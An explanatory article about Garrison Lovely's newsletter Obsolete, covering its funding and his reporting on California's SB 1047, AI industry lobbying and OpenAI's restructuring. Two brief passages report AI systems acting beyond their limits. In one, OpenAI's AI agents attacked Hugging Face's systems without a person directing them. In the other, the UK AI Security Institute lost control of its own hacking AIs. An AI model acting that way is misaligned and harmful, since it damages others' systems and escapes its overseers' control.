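# Obsolete: Garrison Lovely's newsletter and book on the AI industry

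## What is Obsolete, and who writes and funds it?

Obsolete is a free newsletter on the politics and economics of artificial intelligence. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, publishes it on Substack. Readers know it best for its reporting on OpenAI and the company's attempt to restructure as a for-profit business. Lovely's book of the same name came out in September 2026.

Four terms recur in the newsletter and the arguments around it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which Lovely quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era* in October 2024. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, from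 February 2024, describes the usual account of how AGI might lead to superintelligence, in which an AI system becomes capable enough to improve itself and the improved system improves itself again. Some researchers think that many copies of a human-level system would be dangerous enough even without superintelligence.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it has backed much of the work on making AI safe. *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history published by Techdirt, dates the organised movement to February 2012, when Toby Ord, Will MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. It accuses the movement of advertising itself with evidence-based charities for the world's poor and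 then turning to AI doom.

### Origin and name

Obsolete's first post appears to be *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, which Lovely wrote in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The news site Semafor had just argued that effective altruists' inexperience and insularity helped explain the bungled dismissal. Lovely examined the movement's ties to the board and drew parallels between Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

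At that point the Substack was Lovely's personal one, under his own name. By 23 October 2024 he was calling it The Obsolete Newsletter, after the book he was already writing, though the links he shared in April 2025 still led to the old web address. The archive now includes everything from the personal Substack under the new name, so its oldest posts were probably written before the name changed.

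In late 2024 Lovely described the newsletter as being about "the intersection of capitalism, geopolitics, and artificial intelligence", and he kept that wording until at least November 2025. Obsolete is now described as "a publication about the political economy of artificial intelligence". Political economy is the study of how economic and political power shape each other, so the new description covers most of the same subjects. It no longer mentions geopolitics, but OR Books' *Garrison Lovely*, his publisher's biography, still describes Obsolete as covering "the economics and geopolitics of artificial intelligence".

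The book's subtitle changed more, from *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence* in 2024 to the current *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*. The new subtitle makes clear that the book advocates stopping the race, while the old one could have belonged to a business history.

Lovely has always explained the name the same way. He writes that some of the most powerful and best-funded organisations in history are trying to build systems "that would make humanity obsolete", though he calls it "far from clear that they will succeed". He argues that what the companies are attempting is reason enough to scrutinise them and the people who run them, as part of a wider effort to understand and govern the technology. A reader can accept this argument while doubting that AGI is possible. OpenAI defines AGI partly as outperforming humans at most paid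 work, which makes the name less of an exaggeration than it first looks.

### Garrison Lovely

Lovely became known for "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower", an insider's account of the consulting firm that ran as a cover story in the left-wing magazine The Nation. By his count, it was the magazine's fourth most popular story of 2023. He has also written about prisons, psychedelics, alternatives to policing and the welfare of fish, and he hosts a podcast called The Most Interesting People I Know. His subjects include typical concerns of both effective altruists (fish welfare) and the left (alternatives to policing), and both parts of this background are relevant to his funding.

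Lovely's main early work on AI was "Can Humanity Survive AI?", a January 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin about AI, capitalism and the dispute over existential risk. He says it circulated among staff of several US senators and representatives, and he recommends it as the best preview of the book. Yoshua Bengio, one of three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning (the technique behind today's AI), shared it on Facebook, and Yann LeCun, another of the three, left an angry comment.

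Later that year Lovely spent nearly three months reporting full-time on SB 1047, a California bill to make the largest AI developers adopt safeguards against catastrophe. Obsolete's *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047* lists eleven articles from August to October 2024 in ten outlets, including The Verge, The American Prospect and the opinion pages of The New York Times and The Guardian US. He has since written for Bloomberg, Nature and MIT Technology Review. TIME's page *Garrison Lovely* lists two essays, from January 2025 and August 2026.

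He has also been a Reporter in Residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that wants the public to have more say over digital technology. Omidyar Network (2025) named Lovely among the past residents in a notice about its next group of reporters. The programme gives freelancers a stipend, travel money and access to the organisation's partners, and leaves them full editorial control. Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2025)* advertised $8,000 a month from January to June 2025, plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in all. The timing suggests this was Lovely's round, but the advertisement names no reporters. Omidyar Network's *Garrison Lovely*, a profile from the residency, describes his beat as "the intersection of AI risk, economics, and geopolitics", though neither of the newsletter's own one-line descriptions uses the word "risk".

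### Format and readership

Lovely sorts the archive into original reporting, analysis, OpenAI's restructuring and writing for other publications, though posts often combine reporting and analysis. *End of an Era*, for example, covers the resignation of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, and reads his farewell essay closely for signs of frustration. Lovely also looked up Brundage's co-authors on four papers from 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI at the time, five were still there. He granted that five years is a very long time at a start-up and that the count alone proves little. The post ends with the full text of Brundage's announcement, which Lovely had an AI model transcribe from screenshots.

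When Lovely publishes an article elsewhere, he usually posts a notice to subscribers, often with the opening paragraphs and some comment, as he did for the TIME essay of August 2026. The number of posts therefore overstates how much new work appears in the newsletter. Of the twelve posts from late October 2025 to the end of September 2026, two pointed to articles in other publications, three promoted or excerpted the book, and seven were new reporting or analysis.

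The book accounts for much of that. On 28 October 2025 Lovely paused what he called "frantic book writing" to cover a ruling on OpenAI, and promised to return to his "irregularly scheduled programming" after a deadline on 21 November. He sent one notice in December and then nothing until 9 April 2026, when he apologized for being away in *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete Is Available for Preorder* and explained that he had finished the book after nearly three years. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists *Obsolete* as weekly but counts 71 issues by 2026, a little over two a month since the first post.

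Lovely also reposts his work, often in full, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He posted there twenty times between February 2024 and April 2025 under the user name Garrison, and seventeen of the posts linked to the Substack. Forum users award points by voting. The February 2024 post on Altman's chip plans received 286 points, one a year later on Elon Musk's offer to buy control of OpenAI received 152, and a long April 2025 report on OpenAI's plan to abandon its nonprofit roots received 17.

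Obsolete's subscriber count is not public, though Reletter sells an estimate. Likes and comments give a rough idea of readership. Eleven of the twelve posts from October 2025 to September 2026 drew between 6 and 26 likes and no more than eight comments each. The exception, in June 2026, had 131 likes and 82 comments. It argued that leaked OpenAI accounts undercut the tech writer Ed Zitron's case that AI is a financial bubble, and Zitron has a large following. Most email readers never press the like button, so the readership must be much larger than these numbers, but they still look like those of a specialist publication.

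Obsolete probably has most of its influence through other people's work. Lovely reports that The New York Times, The Atlantic, Axios and the Brookings Institution, among others, referred to his SB 1047 coverage, and OR Books says The New Yorker and ProPublica have also cited him. But much of the cited work first ran in other outlets, so these citations are better evidence of Lovely's standing as a reporter than of Obsolete's readership.

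### Funding and independence

According to the newsletter's About page, a grant from JueYan Zhang, through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, partly supports the work, and Obsolete "maintains complete editorial independence".

Zhang runs the fund, which began in September 2023 and pools money from several donors. He spent a decade "earning-to-give" as a hedge fund manager, according to *JueYan Zhang*, a profile on the website of the science philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The phrase comes from effective altruism and means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The fund aims to reduce the probability and severity of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to its own description in Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. The fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, in areas that include governance, technical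 research and the auditing of AI systems. About $4.6 million has gone to 46 projects through Manifund, a website for charitable grants.

So the funder has a position on one of the main questions Obsolete covers. A fund that exists to prevent AI catastrophe presumably considers one a real possibility. It also has reason to welcome journalism that shows AI companies being careless or fighting regulation, and Lovely has written a good deal of that. Funding can influence coverage without Zhang changing a word of it, because a funder can choose writers whose conclusions it already likes, and a writer who hopes for another grant can guess which stories the funder would dislike.

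The worry is also political, because opponents of AI regulation have used donors as a line of attack. The newsletter From the New World called for SB 1047 to be blocked and warned that California was being captured by an "extreme ideology" with money from Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Lovely's disclosure mentions neither man, but it names only the fund and its manager, not the donors whose money the fund pools.

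Lovely's sympathies were public early on. In June 2024 he discussed them on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024). That autumn the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that socialist media had covered the bill with surprising fairness, and quoted Lovely's article in Jacobin as an example. The example is somewhat weakened by Alexander's footnote, which says that Lovely "is himself an effective altruist, one of our few really committed socialists". Alexander added that the two had clashed over socialism and that he was grateful to have Lovely as an ally.

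This makes it unlikely that the grant bought Lovely's opinions. He was writing about AI and human extinction in February 2024, and the About page still had no funding notice in November 2025. It also means that Obsolete doesn't scrutinise the AI safety movement from the outside. But Lovely's views on economics differ from those of a fund run by a former hedge fund manager, and his April 2026 post criticises AI safety for its "narrow focus on technical solutions".

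The disclosure shows readers that the interest exists, which is more than many newsletters offer. It does not give the grant's size, its starting date or the other funding sources that "partly" implies. Reletter lists only free issues, so subscriptions presumably bring in little. Without a starting date, outsiders can't tell whether the grant supported the 2025 OpenAI investigations or only later work. The assurance of "complete editorial independence" comes from Lovely himself. It covers who decides what a post says, but doesn't explain why the funder chose him over other writers.

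Funding matters less for factual claims, since a reader can check a quoted letter or court filing whoever paid for the post. Lovely's choice of subjects is harder to check, and the fairest test is whether he is as hard on safety organisations as on AI companies. Most of the recent archive is about the companies and their allies, but in August 2026 he also reported that the British government's AI Security Institute, which was set up to test AI for dangers, had lost control of its own hacking AIs.

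## What has Lovely reported about SB 1047 and AI industry lobbying?

Lovely's stories on SB 1047 first ran in other outlets. Obsolete collected them after the bill failed, in a post where Lovely called the fight "a really instructive preview into the future of AI politics". Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, later backed a $100 million political group that Obsolete examined in September 2026.

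### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. In a letter to two of the bill's opponents, Wiener (2024) wrote that no publicly released model had reached that amount of computing by July 2024. The final version of the bill also covered anyone who spent over $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) an existing model.

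These developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan that included tests for dangerous capabilities and protection against theft of the model, though they could choose the details. They would also have needed a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut down any model under their control. A company could have owed damages and penalties if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards had fallen short of industry best practice or government standards. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

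Developers already had a general legal duty to take reasonable care, so Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that SB 1047 largely spelled out what care meant for the biggest models. In August, legislators weakened the bill at the request of the AI company Anthropic. Earlier drafts let the state's attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before anyone was harmed, while the final text allowed such suits only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

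### Who supported and opposed it

*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) began the series in The Nation on 15 August. Lovely contrasted AI executives' warnings about their own technology with their response to SB 1047. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us", yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle serious AI risks, but Lovely pointed out that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation.

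On the day of the Assembly vote, Lovely reported in The American Prospect on a push poll (a survey designed to produce the answer its sponsor wants) that the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting. Forty-six percent of respondents opposed the bill and 28 percent supported it. The Chamber had given the result to a Politico newsletter without at first publishing the question, which Lovely obtained. Before asking for an opinion, the pollsters told more than 1,000 Californians that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that such rules could drive jobs out of California.

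The Chamber told Lovely that the question came from the bill's own language. Some of it did, since the bill then included a new state regulator and large fines. But its main duties fell on companies spending over $100 million to train one model, which few people would call small start-ups.

Supporters' polls were slanted too. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70 percent support in a survey whose first question mentioned safety tests and catastrophic harm but no objection to the bill. The institute also designed a fairer poll with an economist who opposed SB 1047. After considering arguments from both sides, 54 percent of voters agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents, according to the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Lovely was right that the Chamber's numbers misrepresented public opinion.

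The same article examined Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, three members of Congress from Silicon Valley who had asked Newsom to veto the bill. Lovely added up donations from their top career contributors and found $4.2 million from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill. The total includes donations from the firms' employees, many of whom presumably live in those districts, so it is better evidence of closeness to the industry than of bought votes. The Prospect corrected an early version of the article, which wrongly suggested that an Andreessen Horowitz partner had seen the poll in advance.

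Some of the industry's own staff disagreed with their employers about the bill. On 9 September Lovely reported in the SF Standard that dozens of AI workers had signed a letter supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) covered the letter the same day and quoted its central claim that testing the most powerful models for severe harms was "feasible and appropriate" for companies. More than 110 current and former employees signed, including Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. They were a small part of the industry, but they knew what the testing would involve, so the letter is good evidence against the claim that companies could not comply.

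Geoffrey Hinton, another of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, shared Lovely's story on X and started an argument with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed "inexperience, naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and overestimates of their employers' lead, VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported. Hinton believed that severe risks could arrive soon, while LeCun thought such fears were premature and bad for open research. They disagreed more about the speed of AI progress than about the bill, and LeCun's view of that speed has held up poorly. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, without a person directing them, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

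Lovely's two stories for The Verge covered the bill's supporters outside the tech industry. The first reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women had urged Newsom to sign the bill. The second, *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, covered an open letter from more than 125 film and television figures, including Jane Fonda and J.J. Abrams. SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills, mostly on issues such as copyright and digital replicas of performers. SB 1047 was the first it had backed that did not directly concern its own industry.

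Actors have no special knowledge of whether the bill would have worked, so the article is more useful for its reporting on Newsom. He had just signed two bills on digital replicas that the union wanted, but had not yet decided on SB 1047. A person in touch with the celebrities said some of them already felt that Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had signed the two bills with great fanfare as a distraction and would then veto the bigger one. Newsom had also said publicly that he wanted to keep California's dominance in AI and feared a "chilling effect" on open-source developers.

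### Andreessen Horowitz and the text of the bill

The harshest story, *Lies and deception*, accused Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of "misleading claims and outright lies". Lovely wrote it with Shakeel Hashim for the AI newsletter Transformer.

One of the firm's main claims, that developers would have "to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for a list of dangerous purposes, was false. Such a rule would have amounted to a ban, because nobody can prove that about a general-purpose AI system. The draft at the time required only "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which it defined as a standard that "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable care", which is easier to meet and has a long history in the courts.

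Andreessen Horowitz did not respond when Lovely and Hashim asked for comment, but it had defended itself in a letter to Wiener six weeks earlier. In the letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted the same definition and complained that the bill gave no other guidance on what reasonable assurance meant. Vagueness is a fair complaint about a law with heavy penalties, but it is different from the complaint that the bill demanded certainty. By quoting the definition, the firm acknowledged that the bill did not demand it.

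Lovely's case was weaker on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would cripple open source because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Lovely and Hashim called this claim false and quoted Wiener, who said the requirement had never applied to modified versions outside the developer's control.

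The bill's text was less clear than that. A June amendment applied the shutdown rule to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but also to "a covered model" without that limit. The firm pointed this out in its August letter. Brookings, which found several of the opponents' other claims false, judged this one more ambiguous. Legislators then added the missing words. The objection was out of date by the time Lovely and Hashim published in September, but that does not mean Li and the firm were lying when they first raised it.

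The dispute over prison was also partly about wording. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. That was false, because the penalty was for perjury, which requires a knowing lie. Andreessen Horowitz said only that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases", which was true of a developer who lied in a sworn safety certificate. Lovely and Hashim objected that the firm had left out the part about lying. Legislators removed the perjury penalty before the final vote.

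Wiener was also inexact in his July letter to the two firms. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but the draft at the time allowed suits over negligent practices before any harm occurred.

### Did the industry just want to avoid regulation?

Lovely stated his thesis most bluntly after the veto, in his Jacobin article *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). He argued that the AI industry mostly does not want regulation and "especially doesn't want to be liable for harms caused by its AI models". He wrote that insiders make other arguments because they can't admit this.

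Several facts support him. The leading companies had already promised governments that they would test their models for dangers, but many of them fought a bill that would have made testing compulsory. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) also found that their letters to lawmakers said little about whistleblowers. The whistleblower provisions were therefore probably not their main objection.

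The thesis fits Google, Meta and OpenAI better than it fits the industry as a whole. Anthropic is the main exception. It wanted the bill to drop enforcement before harm occurred, but proposed that developers share liability when a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. After the August amendments, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, endorsed the bill outright.

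Self-interested opponents can still have good arguments. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. In an extract on the website Cabinets of Wisdom, Lovely asked whether that meant "we shouldn't regulate either". This is a good answer, because a gap in a law is a reason to extend it. But it does not address Newsom's other complaint, reported by Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

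The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a broader version of the same complaint. Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) argued that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Ng also thought the bill was confusing and would have raised costs without making anyone safer. Yoshua Bengio (2024) had answered the point about cost a few weeks before the veto, calling the requirements light and noting that developers would assess their own risks.

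Rules on applications may not be enough. Brookings reported that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open-source models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Someone who does that to build a weapon will ignore rules about how to use AI, which is a strong reason to put duties on the developer. But it also supports the open-source objection more strongly than the argument about shutdowns did. A jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was itself careless, and developers who feared such a verdict might stop releasing their best models, an objection Lovely's reporting does not answer.

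Lovely reported that Li had attacked the bill in Fortune without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI start-up. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited Li in opposing the bill, and Newsom named Li to help advise California on AI rules on the day he vetoed it. Fortune's readers should have known about the investment, but it doesn't affect whether Li was right about the costs to small developers.

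The Jacobin article claims that lobbying caused the veto, but Lovely did not prove this. That October, he pointed out in The Guardian that Andreessen Horowitz had hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom. Those ties suggest that lobbying played a role, but a governor worried about California's lead in AI might have vetoed the bill anyway.

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which California enacted in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. A California State Senate press release described it as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's liability for catastrophes, the part Lovely said the industry minded most.

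### OpenAI and Leading the Future

After the veto, Lovely recommended a New Yorker profile of Chris Lehane, whom OpenAI had recently put in charge of global affairs. Lehane had earlier organised a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. A super PAC is a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not donate to candidates. The AI industry got its own super PAC, Leading the Future, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and that its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

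Lovely examined the group's links to OpenAI on 10 September 2026, in a post that relied mostly on other journalists' reporting. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given the group $25 million. Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Lehane took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policy and, according to WIRED, helped set up the group. One of the group's two leaders had worked closely with Lehane on the crypto super PAC.

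The most direct evidence came from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit allied with the super PAC. In June, Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that an operative had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". Lovely reported that Leamer had written a text message calling OpenAI a funder.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI said it had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity. It added that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". Lehane told WIRED that he was not involved in the group's day-to-day decisions. OpenAI did not answer Lovely's questions.

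The evidence shows that Brockman, OpenAI's president, paid for much of the group and that Lehane, its chief lobbyist, helped start it. Apart from Leamer's message, nothing in the post indicates that OpenAI itself funded the group or controls it now. Lovely's conclusion that OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation "using any means necessary" goes further than this evidence supports. He has a stronger case for his narrower point that Brockman and Lehane could presumably restrain the group if they objected to its methods, which included an allied nonprofit's campaign to pay social media influencers to warn about Chinese AI.

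Lovely added in his headline that only OpenAI's employees seemed to believe the company's denial. He argued that OpenAI keeps its distance from the super PAC partly to reassure them, because AI researchers are scarce and can put pressure on their employers. Many still spoke out. According to Transformer, employees pressed Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules.

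The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections and pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are weak evidence of what voters thought of Leading the Future.

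## What did Obsolete find out about OpenAI's restructuring?

In 2024 OpenAI set out to change its legal structure, a move that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could block. *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* lists seven stories Lovely published about this between February and October 2025. His main finding was that OpenAI left its nonprofit with much weaker control than before and removed the limits on investors' profits. He was the first to report on one important letter, but most of his work was a close reading of material available to others.

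### The structure at stake

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the legal purpose of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board fully controlled this arm through a management company the nonprofit owned. The arm's operating agreement ranked the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could step in if the board neglected the mission.

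OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, though The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The caps would matter only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. Its leaders thought AGI might make it so, and they promised that most of the money would then go to the public.

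In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

### The April letter

On 17 April 2025, more than 30 people asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. They included former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and the Nobel Prize-winning economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Their campaign, Not For Private Gain (2025), based the argument of its 25-page letter on the nonprofit's founding documents. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, and its directors owe the public a duty to advance that purpose. The signatories argued that controlling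 a leading AI company advances it more than any amount of money could. If so, giving up control would breach the directors' duty and exceed the nonprofit's legal powers.

They also warned that the attorneys general would lose their authority over the business, because that authority comes only through the nonprofit. After the change, only shareholders could sue the new company's directors for neglecting its public purpose, and shareholders have good reasons to prefer profit.

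The claim about money is the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI said its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff, and a nonprofit that controls a failing AI company can't do much for humanity. The signatories replied that this assumes the world is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI first. They doubted that because of OpenAI's record of broken promises and rushed safety tests. In his Obsolete story on the letter, Lovely suggested an exception to their rule. He wrote that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might do more good by lobbying for binding limits on advanced AI, though he plainly didn't expect OpenAI to pay that much.

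Lovely obtained the letter, but its organisers published it on 23 April, the day his story ran, so he had little or no head start. He disclosed two ties to the people behind it. One of the three main authors worked for Encode AI, an advocacy group funded by the Omidyar Network, where Lovely was then a Reporter in Residence. Another, former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, had recently left Longview Philanthropy, which employed Lovely as a media consultant in 2022. The story is sympathetic to the letter and gives OpenAI's side mostly through the authors' rebuttals. OpenAI did not answer his request for comment.

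### The reversal and the four predictions

On 5 May OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. Many people saw this as a victory for the critics. Lovely's post that day pointed to a line in Sam Altman's letter to employees, which said OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Normal companies don't cap their investors' returns, so Lovely concluded that OpenAI would probably remove its caps.

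Altman said the profit caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Lovely objected that if competition ruled out profits that large, the caps would never take effect and nobody would need to remove them. Investors who wanted them gone presumably saw some chance of reaching them. This is a good argument, though investors may also have wanted ordinary shares they could easily value and sell.

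Lovely then predicted that OpenAI would abolish the caps. He expected investors not to use their right to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadlines, because they had accepted the new plan in return for the end of the caps. He also predicted that the nonprofit would receive tens of billions of dollars in compensation and spend most of it on OpenAI's services for nonprofits and governments, especially those able to cause problems for the company.

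A week later the campaigners sent the attorneys general a second letter. In it, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why control through shares is weaker than the control the nonprofit already had. A controlling shareholder can choose directors but can't make their decisions for them. By default, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against its purpose, whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice.

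### OpenAI's letter to California

Lovely's clearest exclusive came on 17 May, when he reported on a 13-page letter that OpenAI's lawyers had sent two days earlier to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The lawyers were responding to a petition from a separate coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) denied that OpenAI was converting a charity into a business. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would choose the new company's directors, could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and would have to approve any sale or change of mission. They argued that OpenAI needed the new structure because its rivals were spending so much, with Google spending $75 billion that year and Meta up to $65 billion. They also argued that OpenAI had not diverted charitable assets, because when the nonprofit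 transferred assets to the for-profit arm in 2019, it received a stake that an independent valuation had found fair.

The power to remove directors was news, since Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI had not yet settled the question, and it was good news for the critics who had asked for it. The lawyers also acknowledged that the new company's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, but insisted that the nonprofit would remain in control. Lovely's headline overstated this by saying that OpenAI had "admitted" its nonprofit board would soon have much less power. He was right that a duty to balance was a large change from an agreement that put the mission first, but that duty is part of Delaware law, and the campaigners had made the same point days before.

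He also overstated what the lawyers wrote about investors. Obsolete says they attributed many investors' refusals to OpenAI's "unusual governance structure", but they blamed the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which concerns the kind of stake on offer rather than the nonprofit's control. Obsolete also says the lawyers' claim contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI was seeking. Both can be true, because some investors can decline while others offer more than the company wants.

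Lovely had a stronger case about the letter's attacks on critics. The lawyers accused OpenAI's "most powerful detractors", including Elon Musk, of spreading a false story for commercial gain, and wrote that the petition's legal claims echoed those of competitors. Lovely counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk in a reply to a coalition of nonprofits. Meanwhile OpenAI was emailing the coalition's members to offer a partnership based on trust. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, forwarded both documents to Lovely and complained that OpenAI was implying the group worked with Musk.

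Lovely also found that one of the lawyers' criticisms was unfair. They disputed the coalition's claim that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of its core work, calling it "just not true". But that was still OpenAI's announced plan when the coalition filed its petition on 9 April.

The lawyers also objected to the petition's statement that OpenAI's staff had supported Altman in November 2023 to protect their own money, calling it an "outrageous claim" with "zero support". A former employee who had signed the staff letter backing Altman told Lovely that workers were about to sell shares at the time and had "millions of dollars on the line", but also that many signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. This is only one anonymous account, but it gives the claim some support and suggests that money wasn't the only motive.

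### What the regulators won

On 28 October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on conditions. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice credited pressure from the two officials for OpenAI's reversal in May. They had also secured substantial concessions since then. On safety and security, the new company's directors must now consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of an AI model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

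The agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) also gives the state's attorney general regular meetings with OpenAI and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit gives up important powers. OpenAI must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission. Within a year of the restructuring, two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, must be off the company's board.

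The restructuring removed the profit caps. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26 percent of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant (a right to more shares) that pays out if the company's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* called this "an enormous loss" compared with keeping the caps. That is probably right if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders once imagined. If it doesn't, the nonprofit may well have gained, because its earlier direct stake was reportedly only about 2 percent and the profits above the caps might never have arrived. OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the size of the warrant, so outsiders can't calculate the difference.

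Lovely concluded that the decision had been political. Legal experts had told him that OpenAI should have to prove the change would advance its mission, but both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI is very important to California's economy. OpenAI executives had told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state. The agreement gives his theory some support, because it opens with several paragraphs on jobs, growth and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California. But the attorneys general also won safety powers that OpenAI had not offered in its original plan, which suggests they were doing more than protecting the local economy.

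### How the predictions turned out

Lovely correctly marked his first prediction true, since the new shares have no cap. It was also the easiest of his four predictions to get right after Altman's letter.

He also marked his prediction about the $26.6 billion as "true", because the Japanese investor SoftBank had just approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. The approval is good evidence that investors were not about to demand their money back. It doesn't show that they had agreed not to do so in return for the end of the caps, which was the other half of the prediction.

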